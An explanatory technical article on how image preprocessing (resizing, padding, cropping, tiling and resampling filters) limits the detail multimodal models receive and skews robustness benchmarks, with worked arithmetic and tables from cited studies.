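# How image resolution, resizing and tiling affect the robustness of multimodal models

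## How an image is prepared before a multimodal model sees it

A multimodal model accepts images as well as text. Most such models join three networks, which *Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai et al., 2024) describes as the common approach. A vision encoder turns pixels into vectors (lists of numbers). A connector converts those vectors into a form the language model accepts, and the language model processes them together with the user's question to produce an answer.

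Before a multimodal model receives an image, ordinary image-handling software opens the file, changes the picture's size and shape, and rescales its pixel values. Users rarely notice this step, called preprocessing, but it limits the detail that any later stage can use. If a shop sign spans forty pixels in the photograph and four after resizing, no later stage can recover the lettering from those four.

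Preprocessing can affect robustness, meaning how well a model's accuracy holds up on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded images. Some of the robustness that researchers usually attribute to the model may come from the software that prepares its images.

### One photograph, step by step

Suppose a user sends a phone photograph 4,032 pixels wide and 3,024 high to LLaVA-1.5, an open research model introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). The model's encoder accepts only squares of 336 by 336 pixels.

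A JPEG file holds a compressed description of the picture. The software first decodes it into a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. This photograph becomes about 36.6 million numbers.

Next the software resizes the grid. It computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby old pixels, using weights set by a rule called the resampling filter. The shrink factor, r, is the original width divided by the resized width. Shrinking an image from 4,032 pixels wide to 336 gives r = 12, so each new pixel replaces a block of 144 old ones. If the image is smaller than the target, the software enlarges it, which makes r less than 1 and adds pixels but no detail.

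The photograph now measures 336 by 252, which is not a square. Padding fills the missing 84 rows with a plain colour, which keeps the whole scene but leaves a quarter of the square blank. Cropping shrinks the picture only until its short side fits, so r is 9 and the result measures 448 by 336, and then cuts 56 columns from each side. The resulting image is sharper but loses a quarter of the scene. Stretching divides the width by 12 and the height by 9, so everything in the picture looks too narrow. According to Wang and colleagues, some models before Qwen2-VL resized images straight to the set size, and others scaled them and then padded.

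Normalising changes the pixel values but not the picture's layout. For a pixel value v, the software computes (v/255 − m)/s, where m and s are a fixed mean and standard deviation for each colour. Anyone who knows m and s can reverse this calculation, but cropping an image or greatly reducing its size loses information permanently. Hugging Face's *Image processors*, the documentation of a widely used software library, says that all these operations are meant to make the input match the images on which the developers trained the model. Each model comes with its own settings in a configuration file, so two models can receive the same photograph in different forms. The documentation distinguishes this preprocessing from augmentation, in which developers deliberately alter training images to give a model more variety.

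LLaVA-1.5's encoder is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into small squares called patches and processes each patch as one unit. *Can't Find Waldo* (Schild and de Melo, 2026) gives 14 or 16 pixels as the typical side of a patch. LLaVA-1.5 uses 14, so its 336-pixel square holds 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 patches in total. Each patch covers a 168-by-168-pixel area of the original photograph, which is large enough to contain a distant number plate and the bumper around it.

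The encoder maps every patch to a vector and then, layer by layer, adjusts each vector using the others. LLaVA-1.5 uses an encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. The largest input that any published CLIP encoder accepted was 336 pixels. The connector, a small two-layer network, converts the 576 vectors into 576 visual tokens. A visual token is a vector that stands for one patch, or for several merged patches, in the language model's input. The language model processes these tokens in one sequence with the words of the question, and they are its only source of information about the photograph.

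### Why the software shrinks images at all

Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of patches, and each additional token adds to the time and memory the language model needs. *ERASE* (2026), a paper on discarding redundant visual tokens, puts a 2K image (roughly 2,000 pixels across) at about 3,000 tokens and a 4K image at around 16,000. Developers therefore set a token budget, the maximum number of visual tokens or pixels a system allows per image.

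Merging patches makes the budget go further. The connector in Qwen2-VL compresses each block of two by two patches into a single token. A 224-pixel square contains 256 patches of 14 pixels, which become 64 tokens, and two markers for the start and end of the image bring the total to 66. Leaving the markers aside, an image of height H and width W produces

N = (H × W) / (p² × m²)

visual tokens, where p is the side of a patch in pixels and m is the number of patches merged along each side. *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark for reading long texts from images, works this out for two later members of the same family. An 896-pixel square yields 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, which has 14-pixel patches, and 784 in Qwen3-VL, which has 16-pixel patches.

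At full size and with Qwen2-VL's settings, the phone photograph would produce 15,552 tokens, compared with 576 in LLaVA-1.5. When N exceeds the budget B, the software has to divide the image's width and height by about r = √(N/B). A budget of 4,000 tokens would roughly halve both dimensions of the photograph. Schild and de Melo point out that even models designed for high-resolution input lose fine detail in this way once an image exceeds their budget.

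### Three designs

A fixed-size model such as LLaVA-1.5 resizes every image to one set size. In the same paper, Liu and colleagues describe a variant, LLaVA-1.5-HD, that instead cuts a larger picture into 224-pixel squares, encodes each one separately and joins the results. It also gives the language model a thumbnail, a shrunken copy of the whole image, to show the overall scene. Other developers adopted this method, known as tiling. Two models that used it in 2024 were LLaVA-NeXT, which *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) presents as an improvement on LLaVA-1.5, and InternVL 1.5, from a different group. Tiling reduces the shrinking but does not eliminate it. LLaVA-1.5-HD allows at most six tiles, arranged to suit the picture's shape, so the phone photograph still shrinks by a factor of 6.75 to fit.

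Qwen2-VL uses the third design, native resolution. Vision transformers need information about where each patch lies, and earlier encoders learned a fixed set of positions for one image size. Wang and colleagues replaced that set with a scheme that computes position from a patch's row and column, so the encoder can accept patch grids of many sizes.

| Design | What happens to the image | Visual tokens per image | Early examples |
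|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | The software resizes it to one set size | Always the same number | LLaVA-1.5 (2023) |
| Tiling | The software cuts it into encoder-sized pieces, usually with a thumbnail | Rises tile by tile, up to a maximum | LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL 1.5 (2024) |
| Native resolution | The software keeps it at or near its own size | Grows with the area, up to the budget | Qwen2-VL (2024) |

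Those examples are old, but their designs are still in use. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, October 2026) names tiling and dynamic resizing (its term for adjusting the size image by image) as the common ways of handling high-resolution input. It compares the InternVL family, up to InternVL3.5, with the Qwen family, up to Qwen3-VL. InternVL has kept to tiles and Qwen to native resolution. *VTCBench* also lists the models GLM-4.1V and Kimi-VL among those whose token count varies with image size.

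Some models still use fixed-size input. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026), which deals with energy use on small devices, places InternVL3 and Google's Gemma-3 in this class, but *ERASE* cites InternVL3 as a tiling model. The two labels are probably compatible, since a tiling model that receives only one tile per image works like a fixed-size model. All these families have openly published weights. How commercial services prepare images for their models is a separate matter.

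### Common corruptions and their five levels

A common corruption is an ordinary, non-malicious degradation of an image, such as blur, noise, fog or heavy JPEG compression. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the usual benchmark, ImageNet-C, which is built from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The paper defines corruption robustness as a model's average probability of answering correctly across the degradations that occur in practice, weighted by how often each occurs. It distinguishes this from adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst small change an attacker could devise against a particular model.

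ImageNet-C approximates that average with fifteen algorithms in four groups. The noise group has Gaussian noise, which can appear in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, which bit errors can cause. The blur group imitates an out-of-focus lens, frosted glass, a moving camera and a rapid zoom. The weather group covers snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness. The digital group covers contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each algorithm has five levels of severity, so each photograph has 75 degraded versions.

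To score a classifier on one corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its error rates at the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

The division accounts for some corruptions being more severe than others; fog, for example, hides an object more than a change in brightness does. Averaging the results over all fifteen corruptions gives the mean corruption error. A second version of the score first subtracts each classifier's error on clean images, to separate the decline under corruption from general accuracy.

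Severity levels are program settings, many of them distances in pixels. They are listed in the documentation of YAMLE, a machine-learning package that adapts the ImageNet-C code. Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its neighbours using bell-shaped weights, with a standard deviation of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 6 pixels depending on the level. Defocus blur uses a disc with a radius of 3 to 10 pixels. JPEG quality falls from 25 to 7 as severity increases.

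Those values apply to images of a particular size. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists the ImageNet-C images as 224 by 224 pixels. According to YAMLE's notes, the original code is tied to 256 by 256, perhaps because the fog routine draws its clouds on a map of that size. The settings are weaker for smaller images. The five Gaussian blurs range from 0.5 to 1.5 pixels for 64-pixel images, and from 0.4 to 1 pixel for 32-pixel images. The meaning of "severity 5" therefore depends on the size of the image. A six-pixel blur spreads over about 1/37 of the width of a 224-pixel image, but only 1/672 of the width of the phone photograph, where a viewer would hardly notice it.

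Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, had to modify the corruption code before it would run on images of arbitrary dimensions. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023), which reports on models with 64-pixel inputs, uses the smaller Tiny-ImageNet-C instead of a shrunken ImageNet-C because shrinking could have altered the intended corruptions. A multimodal model that shrinks its input images carries the same risk for every corrupted image it is tested on.

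### Whether the evidence arrived

Suppose a model misreads a departure board in a slightly blurred photograph. The letters may still have been legible when they reached the encoder, in which case the model failed. Or resizing may already have merged them so badly that no model could have read them from that input. An accuracy score counts both cases as the same error, so a published drop in accuracy on degraded images could mostly reflect either model failures or details that never reached the model.

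Some failures occur inside the model but are partly caused by how the image was prepared. Schild and de Melo describe evidence that survives resizing but is split between two patches, or that ends up among so many tokens that the language model gives it little weight.

The difference stays hidden because the person who writes the question and records the correct answer looks at the full-size image and can zoom in, while the model receives the prepared version. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) stress in *Certified Interface Aliases* that nothing in a model's output shows whether the visual evidence reached the language model. In corruption tests, a tester who blurs a large image and judges the blur severe may also be looking at a stronger blur than the one that remains after resizing.

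Cakiroglu and colleagues prove that the evidence is missing in one special case, where two images have opposite correct answers to the same yes-or-no question but preprocessing turns them into exactly the same numbers. They construct such pairs by finding changes to an image that the resizing arithmetic cancels out. Any model must respond to both images in the same way. If it is right about the first with probability p, it is right about the second with probability 1 − p, so its average accuracy over the pair is exactly one half. Only looking again at the original, for example through an enlarged crop, could raise this accuracy; longer reasoning cannot.

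Two different images prove that preparation lost the evidence distinguishing them only if their prepared versions are identical. If even one number differs, some conceivable model could tell them apart. Ordinary photographs don't come in such pairs, so they have to be tested indirectly. The most direct of these tests changes the size of the input image while keeping the photograph, question and model the same. A changed answer may still not be due to lost detail, because resizing also moves the patch borders and changes the number of tokens.

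## Small text and fine detail under a fixed input size

A model with a fixed input size shrinks larger images by a larger factor. Scanned documents fare worst because the scans are large and the letters on them are small.

### A page of 10-point type

An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch measures 2,480 by 3,508 pixels. A point is 1/72 of an inch, so 10-point type is 10/72 × 300, or about 42 pixels, high from the top of the tallest letters to the bottom of a letter such as "g". Fitting the long side of the page into LLaVA-1.5's 336 pixels shrinks it by a factor of 3,508/336, or about 10.4. The type is then about 4 pixels high, and lowercase letters such as "e" and "a" are about 2. With lines 12 points apart, a 14-pixel patch covers about three lines of text.

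Two rows of pixels cannot hold the shape of an "e", which has three horizontal strokes with two gaps between them. Under the sampling limit, a repeating pattern needs at least two samples per cycle. Here, each row of pixels is a sample, and a dark stroke and the light gap beside it make one cycle. The "e" contains two and a half cycles, so it needs at least five rows. After an image is shrunk by a factor of r, it can show only patterns whose cycle was at least 2r pixels long in the original. On this page that minimum is about 21 pixels, but the strokes of a 10-point "e" repeat about every 8.

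Two samples per cycle is a bare minimum, because stripes exactly at that limit can still turn a uniform grey if the pixel borders fall in the middle of the stripes. Finer stripes average out to grey or appear as false, coarser stripes, depending on the resampling filter.

Later stages cannot restore the letter strokes, because each new pixel averages about 109 old ones and many different arrangements of ink have the same average. A model may still give the right answer, since the remaining greys differ slightly from word to word and its language model can guess a stock phrase from context. This guessing fails for text that the context doesn't predict, such as an account number.

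### The smallest readable text

Shrinking a letter leaves fewer pixels to record its shape and makes it take up less of the encoder's input. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*, separated the two effects in five open models of the time. They drew random numbers of three, five or seven digits on a white background, reduced them to between 2 and 20 pixels high, and then enlarged them all to the same size. In every model, accuracy rose steeply between 4 and 8 pixels and then levelled off. They note that people also struggle to read the digits below 8 pixels.

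The researchers then enlarged the digits by up to 5.5 times without adding any detail. Most of the models read the larger digits better, but Qwen-VL-Chat, which was trained on far more text, already read them well without enlargement.

Newer models read smaller text. *Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026) tested 20 commercially served models and several smaller ones on computer-drawn eye charts. Most read at least 90% of characters correctly down to a height of about 5 pixels, whereas GPT-4o needed 7.2 pixels and GPT-5 needed 6.3. At 4 pixels, GPT-6 Astra read 27% of characters and Kimi K2.6 read 40%. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) tested seven models on random five-character codes, which can't be guessed from context. On a 1,024-by-768 image, each model could read half the codes at a capital-letter height of 6 pixels or less. These thresholds are close to the sampling limit of five pixel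 rows for a letter with three strokes.

Vohra and Xu also checked whether shrinking explains the limit on readable text size. Two settings for Claude models shrink large images by amounts that differ by a factor of 1.74. If shrinking explained everything, the size of the smallest readable text should differ by the same factor. On images 8,000 pixels wide, it differed by a factor of 1.73 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. On images 4,096 pixels wide, the factor was only about 1.55, so the prediction is good but not exact.

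In a typical typeface, capitals take up about seven-tenths of the type size. They are 29 pixels high on the A4 scan, but only 2.8 pixels high when the scan is resized to a long side of 336 pixels, which is below every threshold above. The long side would have to be about 600 pixels for the capitals to be 5 pixels high, and nearly 900 for the small letters to reach the same height.

Sharp black letters on a plain background are the easiest case. Tang and Shin also had volunteers film packaging, books and other household objects while walking backwards, so that the same words went from legible to illegible. On these frames, accuracy began to fall when the text was still about 20 pixels high, four times the threshold for clean text. Motion blur and video compression had already damaged the letters.

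Some of that loss was due to the model. Tang and Shin trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL on such footage. On text of 20 pixels or less, the resulting Hawkeye models scored 14.2 and 9.9 points higher than the originals on a measure of word overlap. The Hawkeye models also inserted fewer words that were not on the object, so the improvement did not come from guessing more. Hawkeye enlarges each image threefold before encoding it, which may account for part of the gain.

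Legibility doesn't explain every failure on small print. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) compares models' accuracy on questions given as ordinary text with their accuracy on the same questions shown as images. Very small fonts widened the gap for most of the nine models it tested for this effect, but several still did worse on the images when the print was clear.

### Stretching, padding and cropping

Few images are square, so most must also be padded, cropped or stretched to fit a square input. If the long side of an image is *a* times the short side, padding leaves 1 − 1/*a* of the square blank, cropping discards the same share of the image, and stretching changes its proportions by a factor of *a*. The share left blank or discarded is 29% for an A4 page (*a* = 1.41) and 44% for a widescreen video frame (*a* = 1.78).

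On the scanned page, padding leaves the type 4 pixels high. Cropping to the centre lowers r to 7.4 and raises the type to 5.6 pixels, but removes the top and bottom of the page, where a letter has its date and signature. Stretching keeps the whole page and makes the characters 41% wider than padding does, but no taller.

*Prismatic VLMs* (2024), the main controlled comparison, tests separately trained versions of a model built like LLaVA-1.5 that differ only in how images are made square. It runs the comparison with two encoders, CLIP at 336 pixels and SigLIP, a similar encoder from Google, at 384. The table gives accuracy in per cent on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, and on RefCOCO, which asks the model to locate a described object.

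| Encoder | Test | Padding | Cropping | Stretching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | TextVQA | 44.5 | 48.8 | 49.7 |
| CLIP | RefCOCO | 64.1 | 54.3 | 65.3 |
| SigLIP | TextVQA | 52.7 | 50.4 | 54.9 |
| SigLIP | RefCOCO | 63.1 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

Cropping lowered RefCOCO scores by about ten points with either encoder, presumably because some of the objects lay outside the crop. On TextVQA with CLIP, cropping beat padding by more than four points. Text in photographs is often near the centre, and cropping leaves it larger. Stretching did best on TextVQA with both encoders, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that blank padding wastes part of the input and may look less like the encoder's training images than a distorted picture does. Across all twelve tests, however, stretching's advantage over padding was not statistically significant at their threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.0176).

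Each version was also trained on images prepared in the same way as its test images, so it could adapt to squashed letters or blank borders. An already trained model cannot adapt this way when it receives images prepared differently from its training images, and these results do not measure how much its performance would drop.

Later evidence comes mostly from related tasks. In an image-retrieval test in *RADIO1D* (2026), every model that allowed both did better with the original proportions than with square centre crops, except one model on one dataset. *Charm* (2025), on software that scores the beauty of photographs, found that padding gave worse results than the standard method even though it kept more resolution. *Res-Bench* (2025) tested multimodal models and found that accuracy fell slightly when white borders were added to bring images up to the higher resolutions. The borders covered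 none of the image, so the extra blank tokens seem to have lowered accuracy.

Developers have not settled on one method for fitting images to a fixed input size. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes a recent encoder that shrinks the image until its long side fits, then pads the rest with black. *SigLIP 2* (2025) includes a version that accepts rectangular images, which largely avoids the choice of method. It rounds each side to a whole number of patches, which distorts the width by at most (p − 1)/width for patches p pixels wide. With 16-pixel patches and an image 512 pixels wide, that is under 3%.

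### Small answers in ordinary photographs

Documents are an extreme case, but the same problem affects a street sign in a holiday photograph. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) measured how accuracy depends on the share of the image that the answer occupies. They marked by hand the region containing the answer to each question in the TextVQA validation set and kept the 4,370 questions with only one such region. They then grouped the questions by the region's share of the image area: small (under 0.5%, 773 questions), medium (0.5% to 5%, 2,411 questions) and large (5% or more, 1,186 questions). LLaVA-1.5 divides its input into 576 patches, so 0.5% of the input is less than three patches.

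The researchers first asked each question with the full image alone. They then cut out the smallest square containing the answer, resized it to the model's input size, and supplied it alongside the full image. Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent without and with this crop.

| Model | Small answers | Medium answers | Large answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1 → 55.8 | 19.6 → 52.0 | 36.3 → 45.7 |
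| InstructBLIP | 21.8 → 69.6 | 30.6 → 61.6 | 45.3 → 53.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4 → 70.0 | 47.7 → 65.4 | 50.7 → 57.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4 → 70.4 | 65.1 → 75.5 | 68.6 → 71.1 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 → 75.6 | 72.8 → 81.3 | 69.2 → 71.7 |

The first number in each cell shows only a correlation. Photographs with tiny writing may also be darker or more cluttered, and people may ask harder questions about them. The crop controls for these differences because it gives the relevant region more pixels while keeping the same photograph, question and correct answer. It raised accuracy on small answers by 31 points in LLaVA-1.5 and by 10 in GPT-4o. Four of the five models then did better on small answers than on large ones, so the questions about small writing were not harder in themselves.

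A crop also shows the model where to look, which could help even if size did not matter. To test this, the researchers measured attention, the weights that determine how much one token draws on another. They took the attention from the first token of the answer to each part of the image and divided it by the same measurement for a request to describe the picture in general. In most layers, the region with the answer received more of this relative attention than other regions of the same size. The pattern was about as strong when the model answered wrongly, so in those cases the models had usually located the writing but could not make it out.

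Attention is indirect evidence, and cropping may also help by removing distracting surroundings. Large answer regions already had plenty of pixels, so the gain from cropping them gives a rough estimate of this side benefit. LLaVA-1.5 gained 6 points on large answers and 31 on small ones, which suggests that size accounts for most of the improvement on small answers. The digit experiments of Zhang, Hu and colleagues also support this conclusion, and they had no distracting surroundings because each digit stood alone in the centre of a white image.

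In these experiments, preprocessing probably destroyed the evidence for some small answers. For others, the letters may have reached the encoder intact but too small for the model to use, as happened with the digits that became readable on enlargement. Current models seem to show this second effect too. Vohra and Xu tested Claude on 601 questions about small objects in large photographs, and for 304 of them Claude received the photograph at full size. On those 304, adding overlapping sections cut from the original to an overview still raised Haiku's score by 12.2 points and Sonnet's by 5.3. The researchers believe the sections help because a small object fills more of each image the model receives. Several zooming systems now choose which region to crop automatically.

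### Tiny images enlarged to fit

When an image is smaller than the encoder's input, as with an icon or a distant face cropped from security footage, the software enlarges it. Enlarging a 16-by-16 image to 224 by 224 makes each side 14 times longer, so in an encoder with 14-pixel patches, each original pixel fills a whole patch.

In *LR0.FM*, Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025) tested how well encoders handle such images. Their benchmark covers 66 versions of ten model families, including CLIP and SigLIP, on 15 labelled image datasets. These models classify an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a dog", without using a language model to write an answer. The researchers shrank each image to 128, 64, 32 or 16 pixels on a side, then enlarged it to the model's usual input size.

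Accuracy began to fall at 64 pixels and dropped steeply below 32. One version of EVA-CLIP, a relative of CLIP, averaged 69.6% on full-size images, 65.2% at 64 pixels, 53.5% at 32 and 28.1% at 16. Many of the errors were near misses, such as labelling a vulture as a bald eagle. The shrunken images still showed the broad shape but had lost the detail that separates similar classes.

The usual robustness score divides accuracy on the degraded images by accuracy on the originals. This can flatter a poor model. One model identified 2.7% of aircraft types at full size and 1.0% at 16 pixels, which is pure chance among 100 types, yet it scored 37%, among the highest. Pathak and colleagues therefore multiply the ratio by a factor that approaches zero when a model's full-size accuracy is close to chance:

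adjusted score = (Aₙ / A) × (1 − e^(−200E²))

Here Aₙ is accuracy at n pixels, A is accuracy at full size, and E is A minus chance accuracy. The aircraft score falls from 37% to 2%. A second correction weights the 15 collections so that the overall ranking also reflects those on which models behave unusually, such as satellite images.

Larger models were generally more robust, but a CLIP encoder with an older, non-transformer design and 623 million parameters was less robust than a CLIP vision transformer with 150 million. The quality of the training data mattered more than its quantity. Versions fine-tuned for a particular task were less robust, especially on satellite images and aircraft.

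Models with higher input resolution also tended to do worse on tiny images, which the paper attributes to the images having to be enlarged more. The difference was small for CLIP. On 16-pixel images, the 224-pixel version of its largest vision transformer got 25.7 and 18.2 on the paper's two averaged scores, and the 336-pixel version got 24.4 and 17.8. The pattern is compatible with the finding in *Prismatic VLMs* that raising the input resolution improved results on ordinary photographs, which contain enough detail to fill the larger input.

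Pathak and colleagues also tried super-resolution, in which a second network adds plausible detail while enlarging the image. All five methods they scored gave lower accuracy than plain enlargement. At 16 pixels, the EVA-CLIP model got 25.0% right with plain enlargement in this comparison, and between 8.8% and 20.9% with super-resolution. The super-resolved images looked sharper, but the added detail did not come from the original scene.

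A small change to the encoders worked better. The researchers froze each model and trained extra vectors to add to its patch vectors, so that its output for a shrunken image would resemble its output for the full-size one. At 16 pixels, this raised EVA-CLIP's accuracy from 28.1% to 31.3% and that of a similar model, MetaCLIP, from 23.4% to 30.2%. Both lost a little accuracy on full-size images. The shrunken images contained no more information than before, so at least 3 of the 41 points that EVA-CLIP had lost, and 7 of MetaCLIP's 46, were due to the model rather than to information lost in shrinking.

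## The resampling filter and what it erases

The shrink factor limits how fine a detail a resized image can hold. Depending on the resampling filter, finer detail may fade to grey or turn into a pattern that was never in the scene. Two programs using different filters can therefore shrink the same photograph to the same 336-pixel size and give a model different pictures.

### Resizing as a weighted average

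Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, breaks ordinary resizing into four steps. The software finds where the centre of each new pixel falls on the old grid, collects the old pixels around that point, gives each a weight according to its distance, and adds up the weighted values. It usually handles rows and columns separately, so a single row is enough to show the arithmetic. Counting from zero, new pixel n falls at position x = rn + (r − 1)/2, and its value is

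new(n) = Σ K(x − m) × old(m)

where m runs over the nearby old pixels and K, the filter, turns a distance into a weight.

The usual filters read between one and six old pixels along each row. This works for enlarging an image, when neighbouring new pixels fall between the same few old ones, but shrinking leaves gaps between the pixels the filter reads. At r = 12, as for the phone photograph in LLaVA-1.5, the centres of neighbouring new pixels are 12 old pixels apart, and a bilinear filter reads only the two columns nearest each centre. Over both dimensions, only 4 of every 144 old pixels affect the result.

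Anti-aliasing widens the filter to close the gaps. The software divides each distance by r before looking up its weight, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. For a bilinear filter at r = 2, the weights are (1, 1)/2 without anti-aliasing and (1, 3, 3, 1)/8 with it. The table shows how many old columns contribute to one new pixel at r = 12.

| Filter | Weight of a nearby pixel | Columns read without anti-aliasing | Columns read with anti-aliasing |
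|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | All the weight goes to the closest pixel | 1 | Does not apply |
| Box | Equal for every pixel in range | 1 | 12 |
| Bilinear | Falls in a straight line with distance | 2 | 24 |
| Bicubic | Falls in a smooth curve that dips below zero | 4 | 48 |
| Lanczos | Falls in a ripple, below zero and back above it | 6 | 72 |

The negative weights in bicubic and Lanczos filters sharpen edges. With anti-aliased bicubic at r = 2, an abrupt edge between pixel values of 100 and 200 can come out as 100, 95, 150, 205, 200. A bilinear filter turns the same edge into 100, 100, 150, 200, 200. The bicubic filter's dip to 95 and overshoot to 205 make letters look crisper, but they also add a faint outline that was not in the scene.

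### False patterns

Suppose a photograph shows a window blind whose slats repeat every 13 pixels. At r = 12, only patterns with a cycle of at least 24 pixels can survive, so the slats should disappear. But nearest-neighbour resizing samples every 12 pixels, one pixel short of a full cycle, so each sample lands one pixel earlier in the cycle than the last. The pattern therefore repeats every 13 pixels in the resized image, which makes the slats look 12 times too wide relative to the rest of the scene.

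This is aliasing. A pattern with f cycles per old pixel has rf cycles per new pixel, and changing rf by a whole number doesn't change regularly spaced samples. Here rf is 12/13, which gives the same samples as −1/13. Anti-aliasing averages away most of the pattern before sampling. If the brightness varies smoothly across each slat, a box filter leaves a twelfth of the contrast and a bilinear filter leaves less than 1%.

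*On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) shows the effect on an image of concentric circles that become finer towards the edge. Plain subsampling produced a grid of extra circles, and bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos filters of fixed width also aliased heavily. The same three filters aliased much less in Pillow, a Python image library that widens them to suit the shrink factor, and in TensorFlow with its anti-aliasing option on. OpenCV, another common library, does not widen its bicubic and Lanczos filters. A model that correctly counted the circles in an aliased image could therefore give the wrong number for the original.

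Researchers sometimes shrink a photograph to imitate a view from farther away, but anti-aliased resizing only approximates that view. Shocher proves that the usual method, which stretches one filter to different sizes, cannot reproduce what any camera would record at both two and four times the distance. On photographs from two real cameras, however, a filter derived from the optics was only slightly more accurate than the usual one.

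### The same model with a different library

Two libraries can produce different results even when they use a filter of the same name. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) includes a 6-by-6-pixel test image that nearest-neighbour resizing turns entirely black in Pillow and entirely white in OpenCV, because the libraries round positions differently. On ordinary photographs, the results may look much the same to a person.

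*SysNoise* (2023) measured how such differences affect accuracy by training each copy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs resized in one way and testing it on photographs resized in other ways. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with training methods in rows and test methods in columns.

| Trained with | Pillow bilinear | Pillow bicubic | OpenCV bilinear | OpenCV bicubic | Pillow nearest |
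|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.6 | 76.5 | 75.3 | 74.1 | 72.2 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 | 76.4 | 75.3 |
| Pillow nearest | 74.9 | 75.5 | 76.0 | 76.1 | 76.0 |
| Random mix | 76.2 | 76.3 | 76.4 | 76.3 | 75.9 |

For the classifier in the first row, anti-aliasing mattered more than the shape of the filter. Switching from Pillow's bilinear filter to its bicubic one made almost no difference, but OpenCV's bilinear and bicubic filters lowered its score by 1.2 and 2.5 points, and nearest-neighbour lowered it by 4.4.

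Most of that 4.4-point loss came from a mismatch with training. The copy trained on nearest-neighbour images scored 76.0% on them and did worse on Pillow's smoother bilinear images. Its 76.0% was only 0.6 points below the bilinear copy's score on bilinear images, so the nearest-neighbour images still held nearly all the information the classifier needed. ImageNet photographs are typically only 400 to 500 pixels across, so the shrink factors were small. At r = 12, nearest-neighbour resizing would discard far more and probably reduce accuracy more, even after retraining.

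Training on a random mix of resizing methods almost eliminated the losses from resizing. Several augmentation methods meant to protect classifiers against common corruptions did not reduce these losses, and adversarial training made them worse. Larger networks were generally less sensitive. Over 11 resizing methods, the average loss was 0.4 points for a mid-sized vision transformer and 4.0 points for a tiny network designed for microcontrollers, whose worst loss was 9.3 points.

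These were image classifiers, and comparable accuracy figures for multimodal models are hard to find, but the same kind of mismatch occurs in their software. Hugging Face maintains two sets of resizing code. The default uses torchvision, PyTorch's image library. The other uses Pillow and remains available for older models, for users who need to reproduce the original numbers exactly. Four of those models, including Idefics3 and SmolVLM, were built for Lanczos resizing, which older versions of torchvision lack. A user who selects torchvision on such a version gets bicubic resizing instead.

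Another substitution was accidental. After programmers reorganised the code, SmolVLM's video software ignored the filter setting and used bilinear interpolation. Hugging Face's *Fix SmolVLM video processor resize using wrong interpolation after backend refactor* reports a resulting difference in pixel values of about 0.36, on a normalised scale where black and white are only a few units apart. It gives no figure for the effect on the model's answers.

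NicolasHug (2026), who later connected torchvision's own Lanczos filter to Hugging Face's library, wrote in *Use torchvision's native LANCZOS interpolation instead of PIL fallback* that switching from Lanczos to bicubic or turning off anti-aliasing would affect models, but that the small rounding differences between two versions of Lanczos would not. This is a practitioner's judgement without measurements. The ResNet-50 results support the point about anti-aliasing, but they suggest that switching between two anti-aliased filters may matter little.

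An image may also be resized several times, for example by a messaging app, a website and the model's own software. Halving an image's width and height twice does not generally give the same result as quartering them once. With an anti-aliased bilinear filter, each new pixel is computed from ten old columns after two halvings and from eight after one quartering. Shocher shrank 50 image crops from 2,047 pixels to 255, either directly or in up to five steps. With ordinary library filters, some of a classifier's predictions changed with the number of steps. The experiment measured only whether predictions changed, so the extra steps may have corrected some errors as well as causing others.

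### A visible difference erased exactly

Even a well-made anti-aliased filter can remove a visible difference completely. For bicubic at r = 2, the weights on eight neighbouring columns are

(−3, −9, 29, 111, 111, 29, −9, −3)/256

Now change four neighbouring columns of an image by 1, −3, 3 and −1. For the new pixel whose filter is centred on them, the total change, before dividing by 256, is

29·1 − 111·3 + 111·3 − 29·1 = 0

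The filter for the next new pixel starts two columns further along, so the four changes meet different weights:

−3·1 + 9·3 + 29·3 − 111·1 = 0

One step further, only the last two changes fall within the filter, and their weighted sum is −3·3 + 9·1 = 0. The weights are symmetrical, so the sums on the other side are also zero, and no pixel in the resized image changes. If the pattern moves by one column, it no longer lines up with the filter, and some of the resized pixels change.

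Multiplying the pattern by 20 leaves every sum at zero. The columns now change by up to 60 on the scale from 0 to 255, which is easy to see at full size. Repeated across the picture, the pattern forms a band of stripes that a person can count, but the resampling filter removes them before the image reaches the model.

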